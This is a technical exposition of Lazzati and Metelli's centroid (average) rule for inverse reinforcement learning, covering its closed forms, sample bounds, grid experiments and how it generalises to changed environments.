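The average rule can't give equal weight to every feasible reward, because the set is unbounded and the integral would diverge. Ramachandran and Amir proposed giving equal weight to all rewards with entries between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli object that this favours some policies over others before the expert has demonstrated anything.

In their example, the agent can stay in state s₁ or move to s₂, where it must remain and has two actions to choose from. If the agent is very patient, staying is optimal only when its reward is higher than the rewards for both actions in s₂, which happens a third of the time. Two of the four deterministic policies stay, so each of those has a probability of 1/6 instead of 1/4.

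Lazzati and Metelli propose bounding the values V and penalties c in the explicit form of the feasible set, instead of bounding the reward entries. They let every V(s) range from −C₁k to C₁k and every penalty from 0 to C₂, with equal weight throughout. The factor k depends on the policy because the same range of V fills a different volume of reward space under different policies. With this correction, every deterministic policy has the same total weight.

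The centroid is the average of the feasible rewards under these weights. Since V is equally likely to be positive or negative, it averages to zero and disappears, while each penalty averages C₂/2. The average reward is therefore 0 for the expert's action and −C₂/2 for any other. Shifting and rescaling gives the closed form for a deterministic expert:

- 1 for the expert's action in a state the expert visits;
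- 0 for any other action in such a state;
- 1/A for every action in a state the expert never visits, where A is the number of actions.

The last value arises because the expert could have played any action in those states.

For noisy experts, behaviour determines the penalties and only V varies, so the centroid consists of the penalties alone. If the expert visits every state and C₂ is large enough, the centroid is log π(a|s) for a maximum-entropy expert. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, it is log π(a|s) minus the logarithm of the highest action probability in that state. If the expert chooses a₁, a₂ and a₃ with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the centroid is (−0.36, −1.61, −2.30) for the maximum-entropy expert and (0, −1.25, −1.95) for the Boltzmann-rational expert. Both centroids favour a₂ if a₁ becomes unavailable.

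The two formulas differ by a constant within each state, and this difference matters when the agent can choose between states. If a maximum-entropy expert plays four actions equally often in some state, each action has a reward of −1.39. An agent that plans using this centroid therefore tends to avoid states where the expert was undecided.

Estimating a centroid requires no knowledge of the transition probabilities. For a deterministic expert, the learner only has to see each state that the expert visits. With probability at least 1 − δ,

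log(number of visited states / δ) / p

trajectories are enough to recover the centroid exactly, where p is the chance that one trajectory includes the state it is least likely to reach. With 20 visited states, δ = 0.01 and p = 0.1, this is about 76 trajectories.

Learning from noisy experts requires much more data. For a problem with 20 states and 4 actions, and a maximum-entropy expert that takes each action with probability at least 0.05, the stated bound for an error of 0.1 is about 34 million trajectories. The proof supports only a bound 20 times larger, because it divides by the square of the minimum probability, while the theorem as stated divides by the minimum probability itself.

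### What averaging leaves out

Like the reward that gives 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others, the centroid for an optimal expert contains little besides the expert's behaviour, so it is easy to estimate. In the original environment, planning with it produces a policy that is optimal for the expert's true reward. But if the expert visited every state and there are no new constraints, the best policy under the centroid in any new environment is to repeat the expert's actions, whatever they now lead to. Lazzati and Metelli prove this for an optimal expert, and they prove that for a Boltzmann-rational expert the best policy repeats the expert's most likely actions.

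Lazzati and Metelli run their experiments on 10 × 10 grids with four moves and an action for staying put. In the new environment, each move takes the agent in the opposite direction. A deterministic expert with a discount factor of 0.7 moves right for a few steps and then stops. They plan with the centroid of this expert's reward set, using discount factors of 0.7 and 0.95, and compare the result with a "mimic" policy, whose visits to states and actions match the expert's as closely as possible. They repeat the comparison for a noisy expert with a discount factor of 0.9, using 0.7 and 0.99 in the new environment.

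In both cases the centroid policy resembled the mimic. The main difference was that the mimic gives more weight to states the expert visits often, while the centroid treats all visited states equally. The comparison is qualitative, so it doesn't show whether the centroid policy loses less under the expert's true reward than a policy based on another feasible reward would.

The limitation is easy to see in a grid where the moves are reversed. Someone who had watched the expert walk right would probably guess that the expert wanted to get somewhere, and would press left to reach the same place. The centroid instead gives a reward of 1 for pressing right in the cells where the expert did so. A patient agent still heads for the cell where the expert stopped, because staying there earns 1 at every step. The person's guess relies on prior knowledge about what people value, which the average rule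 deliberately leaves out. Assuming that rewards depend only on the state builds in a similar guess. According to Lazzati and Metelli, earlier work had already found that the maximum-entropy centroid can fail in new environments, and responded by adding assumptions about the reward.

With five actions, the value of 1/A for unvisited states gives an agent 0.2 per step there, compared with 0 for departing from the expert's actions in states the expert visited. An agent that can't take the expert's action may therefore prefer states the expert never visited, even if the expert had good reason to avoid them.

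### When the bounds or weights decide

After rescaling, the centroid doesn't depend on C₁ or C₂. This is an advantage over the worst-case rule, but it relies on giving every penalty the same range. If a₁ is unavailable and a user believes that r₃ could be as low as −3, while the other bounds stay at −1 and 1, the two rules no longer treat a₂ and a₃ alike, even though the demonstration hasn't changed. The agent can now lose up to 4 by wrongly playing a₃ but only 2 by wrongly playing a₂, so the worst-case rule plays a₂ two-thirds of the time. The average rule with equal weights always plays a₂.

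Equal weight on all policies in the original environment doesn't guarantee equal weight in a new one. Lazzati and Metelli show this with a state in which both actions originally keep the agent where it is. In the new environment, a₁ still does this, but a₂ moves the agent permanently to another state. For a very patient agent and C₁ = 1, the probability that staying is optimal is 0.48 if C₂ is 0.2, 0.33 if C₂ is 2 and 0.27 if C₂ is 10.

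In states the expert never visits, the weights alone may determine which action the agent plays. If policies have unequal weights, the centroid's reward for an action in such a state is the share of the weight on policies that play it there, among those that agree with the expert elsewhere. (The printed formula sums over the policies that don't play it, which contradicts the value of 1/A for equal weights.) For example, if two actions have weights of 1/3 and 2/3 and the agent's choice doesn't affect later states, the agent plays the second action.

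Even the position of the bounds can matter. Suppose a₁ is unavailable and the agent may also stop, for a known reward of 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a₂ and a₃ each have an average reward of 0.375, so the agent should take one of them. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, the average is −0.625, so it should stop. The worst-case rule agrees in both cases. The demonstration fits both ranges equally well, but watching the expert choose once between a₂, a₃ and stopping would show which range is right.
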